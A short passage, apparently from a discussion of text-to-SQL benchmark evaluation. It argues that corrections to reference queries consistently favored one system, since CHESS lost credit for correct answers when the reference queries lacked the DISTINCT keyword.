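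The threshold is too high in one respect, because many corrections would affect both systems equally or not at all. But it also depends on the corrections not consistently favoring either system. That condition didn't hold, because CHESS repeatedly lost credit for correct answers when reference queries were missing the DISTINCT keyword.
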